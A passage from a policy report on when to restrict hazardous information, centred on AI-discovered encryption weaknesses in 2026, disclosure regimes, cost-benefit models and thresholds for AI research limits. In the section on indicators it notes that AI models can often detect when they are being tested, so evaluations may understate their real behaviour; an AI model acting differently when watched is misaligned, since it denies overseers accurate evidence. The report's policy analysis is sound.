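| 16 November | Anthropic shares its lattice drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government | Nothing |
| 28 November | *The Guardian* reports that AI companies are holding back significant findings | A rumour without details |
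| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers, and outside cryptographers publish an assessment | The full lattice results |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that companies have disclosed other discoveries | Some encryption in use has weaknesses |
| 3 December | NIST says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards | A stricter timetable for retiring older methods is coming |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers |
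| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA may restrict such research | The outline of a proposal |

The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they have declined to publish exact discovery dates. In his account of the summer talks, VandeHei describes general progress but does not say when anyone found a particular weakness. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the reports were prompt or work out how long the government had known before it warned the public.

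### What the review group assessed

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, announced itself in late November, amid the rumours. Anthropic had sent the lattice results to several CIRG members on 16 November, 14 days before the group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The group had to explain why an attack can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless. The reason is how the computation it requires grows with the size of the problem, which cryptographers call *n*. For Anthropic's attack, the growth is quasi-polynomial, which is faster than any fixed power of *n* but much slower than exponential. For example, when *n* rises from 256 to 1,024, a hypothetical attack that takes 2^n steps goes from 2^256 steps to 2^1,024, while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps goes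 only from 2^64 to 2^100.

The number of operations Anthropic's attack needs grows in the second way but starts enormously higher. CIRG estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Known attacks need far fewer operations, and even they are far beyond practical reach. The slower growth also matters less here because stronger versions of the two standards keep *n* at 256 and add more components of that size.

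CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to the post-quantum standards and to use the highest security level each application can support. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly. It asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are also useful evidence, but companies rarely have a reason to publish them.

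Two weeks was probably enough to decide whether the attack threatened current standards, because the margin was large. Anthropic also supplied a version of its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so the reviewers could concentrate on how much computation the attack required. They had less basis for predicting how the attack would develop. They expected someone to improve it soon, but did not know whether the improvements would reduce the computation required at the sizes people use.

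CIRG's assessment does not cover the withheld weaknesses. Outside experts have published a judgement of the findings that posed no immediate danger, but not of the findings behind the NSA's warning.

### What the agencies told the public

On 2 December the NSA issued a joint statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The agencies said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use, but judged that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk.

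The NSA used more urgent language in its own press release, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in part in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The agency told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat." It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes a mathematician who called such a warning "quite rare."

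The two announcements are compatible if the danger is some time away and the repairs will take a long time. But without knowing what the weaknesses are, an organisation cannot tell whether to spend money on fixing them this month or next year.

A day later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. NIST appears to have been referring to the published lattice work, so its statement doesn't establish how serious the withheld weaknesses are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by 1 January 2031, and advised most users to take a "measured approach."

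Specialists looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance, which told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA had not called these methods broken and does not currently approve any of them for national security systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, nonetheless inferred that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. He considered RSA a possible stopgap. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk.

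An engineer deciding what to replace first could get opposite advice about RSA from these two people. Meanwhile, attackers had learned that AI could find weaknesses and had some idea where to look. In Bostrom's terms, the government had contained the data hazard while releasing the idea hazard and creating an attention hazard. It could hardly have avoided this altogether, since attackers can learn that encryption has a problem from any warning strong enough to make people replace it.

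### The case for delay

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Publishing the methods immediately would take away that time. The companies have therefore restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening the safeguards that stop models from helping users develop attacks on common encryption.

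Encryption takes a long time to replace because so many systems use it. A company can fix a flaw in its own program with an update, but two computers can adopt a new encryption method only if both support it. Some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and employ many engineers, yet they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027, although they expect to finish critical systems earlier. Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Hospitals and water companies will probably take longer.

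Secrecy does not protect against an attacker who finds the weaknesses independently. According to the companies, two teams separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that this could happen. The teams have not disclosed whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third team with a similar model could probably find them too. If they found different ones, rediscovery may be less likely, but there may be many more weaknesses left to find.

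Delaying disclosure also does little to protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. New encryption protects only future messages, so anyone who later learns how to break the old encryption can still read the recordings. Secrecy gives those messages time to lose their value, but some, such as those containing medical records, stay sensitive for decades.

### Soghoian's criticism

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, objected more to the silence around the withheld methods than to the withholding itself. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he wrote that those who know are, as he understands it, "sworn to secrecy," and that anyone who spoke out would risk losing access to the most important event in their field. He cites no written agreement. Prince's remark that his company could not yet give all the details fits this claim, but does not show who imposed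 the silence or on what terms.

Soghoian feared that people without reliable information would panic and replace their systems too quickly, which can take important ones out of service. He thought the result would probably resemble the repairs before 2000, when programmers had to fix software that stored years as two digits, but without the years of planning and testing. The price of bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply after the announcement. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into what he regarded as a strategic priority, not an emergency.

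Much of what Soghoian wants would not require revealing a method. CIRG described how much computing the lattice attack needs, which standards it affects and what users should do. A similar statement about the withheld weaknesses would let organisations set priorities. Naming the affected algorithms would narrow an attacker's search somewhat, but the NSA's guidance has already encouraged experts to guess which ones they are. If those guesses are wrong, defenders will work on the wrong systems.

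He also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to read other people's messages. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. If the agency did know, disclosing them could have let the world start replacing the affected encryption earlier and at a more manageable pace.

### The proposal to restrict research

Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three measures. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work would need US security clearances, commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

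Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was right that government officials decide "who sees what when." Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. The same objection applies to most restrictions by a single country. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Clearances would also exclude many of the foreign experts whom American AI companies employ, and some cryptographers abroad feared that officials might classify their own work and forbid them to see it.

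In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues from two historical cases. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Later, the NSA influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys, as part of its secret efforts to undermine encryption. NIST withdrew the standard after the 2013 disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

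Both episodes show why outsiders need to be free to look for flaws, including in systems that the government recommends, and why many cryptographers would hesitate to give the NSA a first look. They do not show that publishing an attack immediately is safe, because both concern attempts to weaken encryption.

The case for delaying publication doesn't justify stopping research. A company that withholds a finding can still warn defenders about it, but it has to do the research first. The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a result that does not exist. That argument is stronger if AI companies cannot protect their secrets, but it assumes that rivals will not find the same result on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

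### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA had sought an early look at cryptography research once before. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that academics would accept. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, which recommended a voluntary system in February 1981.

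Under this system, an author could send a manuscript to the NSA before publication. If the NSA objected, it would ask for changes or a delay and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and the author remained free to publish. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented from its recommendation.

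A 1989 case shows the limits of voluntary review. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. Someone who had reviewed the paper then gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Merkle had described new ways to encrypt data, which would have helped defenders. An agency that breaks codes may have reason to object to such a paper even when publication would make the public safer.

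The first look that the NSA now wants resembles the 1981 system without its safeguards. Reuters does not mention an appeal committee or a right to publish over the NSA's objection. Making it compulsory would also require a legal basis, because ordinary classification does not cover private research and cryptography has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

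The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of an undisclosed flaw submits it to a board of representatives from about ten departments and agencies. The board either tells the manufacturer, so it can repair the flaw, or keeps the flaw secret so the government can exploit it.

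The board weighs four kinds of interest:

- defence, including how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, and whether users can and will install a fix
- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, including whether another method would serve the same purpose
- commerce, including the risk to American companies if the government's knowledge became public
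- relations with other countries

If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year until someone discloses or repairs the flaw. These reviews have sometimes led to disclosure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that had gone through the process in earlier years. It did not report how many flaws the government was still keeping secret, so the figures do not show how often the board favours secrecy.

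The board members from the NSA, the CIA and the FBI have an interest in secrecy because their agencies can all use undisclosed flaws in their work. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat. The departments of Commerce and Homeland Security have more reason to want flaws fixed, but no member represents the public or independent researchers. Soghoian thinks the process leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption at all.

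Even if it did, its usual remedy of having officials privately tell the manufacturer about a flaw would not work well here, because a mathematical method has no manufacturer and nearly everyone who uses it would need to act. The board's criteria are still sensible ones for assessing the 2026 findings. The affected methods may be very widespread, AI is making rediscovery more likely, and users have a replacement available but will be slow to adopt it. All of this favours telling defenders as much as possible. The main argument against doing so is the value of the weaknesses to an agency that breaks codes.

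| Arrangement | Who decides | Independent check | When someone must reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 voluntary review | The author, after hearing the NSA | An advisory committee with a majority from outside the NSA | No scheduled date |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | A board of government agencies | None outside government | Every year |
| 2026 encryption weaknesses | The companies, in close consultation with the government | None published | No announced date |

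### What should end the secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced when, or whether, they will publish their methods. An obvious time would be after organisations have replaced the affected encryption, but they will finish years apart. The two companies and Cloudflare are aiming for 2027, while an executive order from June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the US government's most important systems. Some old devices will never get new encryption, so if the companies waited for every device, they would never publish.

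A better trigger for publication would be the date on which NIST stops accepting the affected encryption methods for important systems. Soghoian reports that NIST plans to issue a faster timetable for retiring older encryption, although Reviery could not find it on 7 December. If a company published the weakness some months after NIST's cutoff, users would have a clear deadline. The company would not have to measure how many systems worldwide had changed, and owners of old equipment could not delay publication by doing nothing.

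The secrecy should end sooner if another researcher publishes the weakness or an attacker uses it, because withholding the details then mainly hinders defenders. Officials could also watch for when public tools make the weakness easy to rediscover. CAISI already tests open-weight models, and it could ask each new one to look for weaknesses in the affected methods without giving it the answer. If a model that anyone can download found the withheld weakness, continued secrecy would protect little. CAISI would have to run the test securely, because a successful answer would reveal the weakness.

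Neither event is certain to happen on time. NIST could delay its timetable, and an attacker who found the weakness would try to hide it. The companies therefore also need a deadline for publishing, which can be extended only if reviewers who have seen the findings give written reasons. Yearly reviews, as in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, would be too slow because the companies' own migration should be over by mid-2027. A review every three or four months would better suit the pace of AI.

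Some information could come out before any of these events. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence now and publish which encryption methods are affected and roughly how much computing an attack needs. This would also guard against a false alarm like the one over botulinum toxin in 2013, which secrecy prolonged. The companies could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their research records, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. When the secrecy ended, outsiders could use the code to confirm that nobody had altered the records since, and so check what the companies knew on the day they published the code.

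## Indicators and thresholds for restricting information

Nobody has said what would end the secrecy about encryption, and in most of the other cases nobody had clearly defined a trigger for restriction in advance.

| Case | What people measured or judged | Level that called for action | What followed | Whether the restriction could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Whether data fit a legal definition | None, because such data are secret by default | An injunction against a magazine | Officials can declassify data and must check their guides every five years |
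| Bomb manuals | How easy they were to get and how often suspects had them | None | A crime that depends on intent or knowledge | Congress would have to change the law |
| Chemical accident scenarios | Added risk of crime and accidents prevented | None | Reading rooms | Officials could change the rule but have no date for reviewing it |
| Government maps | Usefulness to attackers, other sources and public benefit | Useful, hard to replace and more risky than beneficial | Agencies alter or withhold data | Agencies can reconsider but have no deadline |
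| Bird flu papers | Possible harm and benefit | Harm greater than benefit | Advice to withhold details | The board reversed its advice after about three months |
| 2026 biology policy | Likely results of an experiment | A "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes, with serious consequences | A ban on federal funding | The White House must review the policy every four years |
| Ten-year risk assessment | Likelihood and consequences of catastrophes | None | A report to Congress | There was no restriction |
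| Open AI models (proposed) | The education and materials an attacker would need | Risks that substantially outweigh benefits | No restriction so far | Officials could lift limits on release but could not recall released weights |
| Pathogen data (proposed) | What an AI model could learn from the data | Any of four restricted levels | Tiered access | A board could revise the levels, and an outbreak would suspend them |
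| Encryption weaknesses | The danger of publishing the methods | None published | Secrecy and a public warning | The companies have announced no date |

None of these triggers ties a restriction to a number that someone could measure and check. Some depend on categories, which are quick to apply but go out of date. Others depend on weighing risks against benefits, which can account for anything relevant but gives unstable answers, as the two votes on the bird flu papers showed. To improve on these triggers, reviewers first need to identify the quantities that determine whether a restriction is worthwhile.

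### A simple model

A restriction is useful if it prevents more harm than it causes. A rough estimate of the harm it prevents is:

**Expected harm avoided = attempts per year × fall in the chance of success × harm per success × years of protection**

A restriction stops protecting people when someone rediscovers or leaks the information. Reviewers subtract the drawbacks of restriction, such as delayed research and the cost of checking users, from the benefit of that protection.

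In an example with invented numbers, 20 groups a year try to misuse an unpublished method. Withholding the method lowers each group's chance of success from 2% to 1.5%, and each success would cause $200 million of harm. The restriction therefore avoids 20 × 0.5% × $200 million, or $20 million of expected harm a year. It costs $10 million to set up and $5 million a year to maintain, or $60 million over the ten years until the next review.

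| Years until rediscovery | Harm avoided | Net benefit if the restriction lasts ten years | Net benefit if officials lift it at rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 million | −$50 million | −$2.5 million |
| 1 | $20 million | −$40 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $0 | $35 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $40 million | $65 million |
| 10 | $200 million | $140 million | $140 million |

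If officials leave the restriction in place for the full ten years, it does more good than harm only if the information stays secret for at least three years. If they lift it as soon as the information gets out, eight months of secrecy is enough. A reliable way to end restrictions therefore makes it reasonable to impose some that would otherwise do more harm than good.

How much a restriction lowers each attempt's chance of success matters just as much. If the method is already public and copies remain in circulation, a restriction might lower that chance by only 0.1 percentage points. It would then prevent $4 million of harm a year but cost $5 million a year to run, so it would never be worthwhile, however long it lasted. A restriction could even raise the chance of success if secrecy hinders defenders more than attackers, and it could increase the number of attempts if it attracts attention.

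Harm per success is the least reliable figure, because a very unlikely catastrophe can dominate it. If one success in a thousand led to a disaster costing $1 trillion, the average harm per success would rise by $1 billion, to six times the figure in the example. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so reviewers could calculate the result with and without the catastrophe to show whether the case for restriction depends on it.

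### How long a secret lasts

The best recent evidence on rediscovery comes from software. Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, that people report "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba more than once. He was replying to a developer who had seen several groups using AI find the same flaw before its planned disclosure. For these flaws, secrecy would have lasted weeks or months. The estimate is informal, and the true rate of rediscovery could be higher because attackers who find a flaw don't report it.

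A controlled test gives a more mixed picture. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six software flaws that they linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. They gave other models the files containing the flaws, without describing them, and let each model try three times per flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts. It found one flaw every time and another twice, but never found the other four when looking for them. (It came across one of those four while looking for something else.)

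Real attackers would have to find the right file themselves, but they could search for much longer than the 15 minutes the test allowed for each stage. The uneven results suggest that using one average rediscovery time for a whole class of information could mislead, because some items may stay secret for years and others for only days. Rediscovery takes longer when each attempt requires a laboratory, so these figures are of little use for estimating rediscovery times in biology.

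### RAND's five-by-five matrix

RAND's 2025 framework for biosecurity research replaces the calculation with scores. Atanda and colleagues designed it for research that an institution has not yet published. The lead researcher first completes a ten-question form, which takes less than half an hour, and submits it with the project proposal. If the project seems unlikely to produce hazardous information, the researcher answers only the first question. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the project's start. The researchers complete both forms again when the project ends, and the institution's leaders compare the two sets of answers. The second assessment could identify an unexpected hazard like the Australian mouse virus result.

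On the longer form, researchers score four questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain) and four about consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They average each set, adjust the averages using a worksheet, and look up the result in a five-by-five grid to find which of four risk groups the project belongs to. Each group has a recommended response. For example, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 is an intermediate risk, so the researchers would publish it without the methods or sensitive data.

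The process is quick and leaves a record that a later reviewer can check. But grids of this kind have well-known faults. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed them mathematically and identified four:

- A typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%.
- It can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.
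- Its categories are a poor guide to where to spend money on reducing risk.
- The scores require subjective judgement, so two people can rate the same risks in opposite ways.

The second fault is that a grid can rank a study with less expected harm above one with more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grid gives a likelihood score of 1 to anything below 20% and 2 to anything from 20% to 40%, and gives the same consequence score to any harm between $10 million and $100 million. Study A has a 19% chance of causing $90 million of harm, and study B has a 21% chance of causing $11 million. B gets the higher likelihood score and the same consequence score, even though A's expected harm is about $17 million and B's is about $2 million.

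Cox found that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when more frequent risks tend to be less severe. Many information hazards fit that description. Hoaxes and failed attempts are fairly common, while a successful pandemic attack would be extremely rare.

Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their lowest likelihood score can cover chances as different as 0.01% and 1%, which for a harm of $10 billion mean expected losses of $1 million and $100 million. They advise calculating the expected harm directly for unlikely but severe cases. This suggests using the grid to clear the many harmless items quickly and calculating expected harm for the few that might be catastrophic. A government reviewing old publications would also need a different set of responses.

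### Indicators and how they mislead

Reviewers cannot directly observe most of the quantities in the model, so they need indicators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking three questions about anything a government uses as a threshold: how early officials can know its value, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The report concerns AI regulation, but the questions apply equally well here.

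| Indicator | When reviewers can know it | Whether outsiders can check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, cost and time needed | Prices immediately, skill only by testing people | Easily for prices | The thing that got cheaper may not be what was stopping attackers |
| Results of controlled tests | Months after a new tool appears | Yes, if researchers publish their methods | The tools and participants may differ from those in a real attack |
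| Misuse attempts | After they happen | Rarely, because companies hold the records | Better detection can look like more misuse |
| Strength of defences | Once defenders report on them | Partly | People may not be using a defence that exists |

Prices are the easiest indicators to follow, but a fall in the price of DNA synthesis makes little difference to someone who lacks the skill to use the DNA. Computing power is a similar indicator for AI. Developers can estimate how much they will use before they train a model, but Bommasani and colleagues consider it a weak guide to risk, partly because better methods keep reducing the amount a given capability requires. They recommend using it at most as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. The price of DNA synthesis would suit the same limited purpose.

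Controlled tests come closest to measuring how much the chance of success falls. A poor result can mean that the information is harmless, but it can also mean that the participants had too little time or an outdated AI model. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may underestimate what the models would do in real use.

Different measures of misuse can lead to different conclusions about the danger. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Of 1,061 software flaws that people found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But attacks were coming sooner, with half of the first confirmed attacks occurring within 80 days of a flaw's disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier.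 A reviewer who looked only at the rate would see no change and miss this increase in speed.

Rare attempts are even harder to interpret. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a basic laboratory but never carried out the large attack it planned. The case is evidence that open literature can encourage an attempt but may not be enough for it to succeed. A count of attacks would have been zero. Counts also fall when a restriction works, which can make the restriction look unnecessary.

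In the best new evidence on defences, the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared them with technology companies in China and Russia, which could not join. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to those without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

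However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 flaws, the share is 1.4%. If defenders then disclose another 1,800 flaws that nobody exploits, the share drops to 0.5%, although attackers still exploit 14. The share fell most for flaws that attackers were already using when the companies disclosed them, which fits Mosk's view that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. But a reviewer who relied on the share alone would greatly overstate how much safer people had become. Mosk could also see only when companies issued fixes, not whether customers installed them.

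The study gives some support to tiered access, because defenders used a restricted tool productively without an obvious increase in attacks. It can't show whether releasing Mythos to everyone would have been worse. The restriction left companies outside the programme with weaker tools for protecting their software.

### Thresholds for review, restriction and loosening

A government should need much less evidence to start a review than to impose a restriction, because a review takes up some experts' time, while a restriction burdens everyone who uses the information. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a similar recommendation for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all intellectual work. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set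 factor, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for pausing the project, so that leaders had time to respond.

AI companies already had triggers of the second kind. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. Anthropic set the factor at four and Google DeepMind at six. Reviewers of public information could likewise reassess it whenever the price of an important piece of equipment halves.

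Here is how the thresholds might look for a class of laboratory methods that AI could help novices use. The numbers are invented.

| Decision | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Early review | The price of a key service halves, or a trial cannot rule out that a public AI model doubles novices' chance of success | Reviewers answer one question by a deadline |
| Restriction | Two separate trials show that the chance at least doubles, and the expected harm avoided exceeds the benefits lost | Temporary limits with an end date |
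| Loosening | New trials show an increase of less than half, a defence makes the methods far less useful, or someone else publishes them | Access widens in stages |

The thresholds for review and restriction use the same figure, but a review should start if the top of its plausible range is above two, while a restriction should require the bottom of the range to be above two. The early 2026 laboratory trial of novices had a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so it would start a review but could not justify a restriction. The reviewers' obvious next step would be to commission a larger trial.

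The threshold for loosening restrictions is lower than the threshold for imposing them, so that small changes in the evidence don't switch the rules on and off. Every change causes disruption, and scientists need to know which rules will apply when their experiments end.

There is little precedent for deciding in advance when to loosen controls. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly say how a country can withdraw. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit on the computing power used to train AI. A fixed end date is easy to verify but a poor measure of whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety and preparedness is the most accurate measure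 but is harder to verify. An absence of incidents is only weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke would combine them in a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If countries could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

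An end date works well for restrictions on information that is already circulating, since letting the restriction lapse only restores the previous situation. It is riskier for unpublished information, because publication is permanent. Whether information is released by default on the end date should depend on the available defences. Once most users have replaced a weak encryption method, publication can be the default. For a pathogen with no treatment, reviewers should have to decide by the deadline, but the information should stay restricted if they miss it.

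### Changing the thresholds themselves

A threshold can also become obsolete. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold sorts them into two groups, and that officials tend to choose measures for being easy to quantify rather than for being important. They want governments to be able to change what is measured as well as the cutoff. Their example is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Regulators can also consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the limit.

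US biology policy dropped its list of agents only after 14 years and several controversies. Scheduled updates between ten-year reviews would be a better time to replace a measure that no longer works.

Officials could also misuse flexible thresholds, raising one when crossing it would be inconvenient or lowering one to restrict information they dislike. They could guard against this by announcing changes before the relevant results are known, publishing their reasons, and applying both the old and new measures for one cycle.

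### Restrictions on AI research

The most ambitious recent proposal for restricting technical knowledge concerns AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people until they can do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Since better algorithms could make up for less computing power, it would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

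An international body would class restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The body could move the boundary between the two classes as conditions changed or when a researcher asked it to. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

This arrangement is adaptable, but it gives the body great power over what scientists may discuss. The case for the arrangement depends on the view that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, which makes the harm per success in the model almost unlimited. People who think extinction very unlikely will see little reason to accept the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

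Enforcement would also be difficult. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures that could help countries check or encourage compliance, including interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies and reviews of results before publication. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects, and automated checks of computer code the most promising way to monitor known organisations.

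Small experiments are the main gap in enforcing a ban. Scher cites a study of two large AI models, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new algorithms behind them with the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced AI chips. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. Large experiments are easier to detect, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, so a ban could slow progress even if it didn't stop every violation.

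Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its previous level. If discoveries came in proportion to effort, a fall to 10% would make rediscovery take ten times as long. But they may not, since AI could do more of the research with very few people involved. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Those risks should be counted alongside the benefits lost, and they would increase with the number of people a restriction covers.

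Smaller restrictions have the same enforcement problem. A threshold is of little use if officials cannot tell whether people are obeying the rule it triggers. Officials can fairly easily verify that a database's operators check its users, but it is harder to verify that colleagues are obeying a ban on discussing a method.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should not have to wait for harm before acting. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They also cite the early internet, which was designed for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers warned about its weak security long before 1988, when a graduate student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. By then the design choices were hard to reverse, and many of the weaknesses remained.

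The argument for waiting is that early alarms are often wrong. Most of the hurried removals of US map data after September 2001, for example, appear to have been mistakes. An unnecessary restriction can last for years because people who lose access may never find out what they are missing and so are unlikely to complain.

The earlier example can show when each approach is better. Suppose reviewers think someone is equally likely to rediscover the method after one year or after ten, and that they could find out which through a year-long study.

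| Policy | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Restrict now for ten years | $50 million |
| Wait for the study, then restrict only if the secret would last | $62.5 million if waiting costs only a year of protection, or $0 if the method becomes public in the meantime |
| Restrict now, and lift the restriction after a year if someone has rediscovered the method | $72.5 million |

Waiting for a study to finish is better than imposing a fixed ten-year restriction if the information will still be worth restricting when the study ends. This is sometimes true of old material, because people have already had years to copy it and another year of access may make little difference. If the information is about to be published for the first time, waiting could eliminate the whole benefit of restricting it. Weak evidence is therefore a better reason to delay a new publication than to remove an old one.

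A temporary restriction has the highest average in the example, but only because officials lift it promptly when it stops being useful. If they never lifted it, the result would be the same as a ten-year restriction. An official who restricts information on weak evidence should therefore have to start a study at the same time and set a date, perhaps a year away, on which the restriction ends unless the results support it.

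## Choosing reviewers and managing their conflicts of interest

Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to bias a decision, but reviewers still have to judge whether a trial was fair, how much harm an attack would do and what open access is worth. Most people qualified to make those judgements would gain or lose from the decision.

### Who has a stake

Researchers want to publish, and a restriction can end work that took years to build. Companies' interests vary. A company that sells access to a closed AI model may welcome limits on open weights, while one that gives its weights away would oppose them. A DNA supplier that already checks its customers may want a law that makes its competitors do the same.

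Security agencies may keep too much secret, because officials are more likely to get into trouble for a leak than for an unnecessary restriction. Some agencies also have their own use for the dangerous information. The NSA, for example, both protects codes and breaks them.

Many other experts depend on one of these groups. A university scientist may get grants from a government agency, data from a company and a security clearance from the defence department, and any of the three can withdraw what it provides. People who warn about hazards for a living also have a stake, since their jobs and donations depend on others believing the danger is serious.

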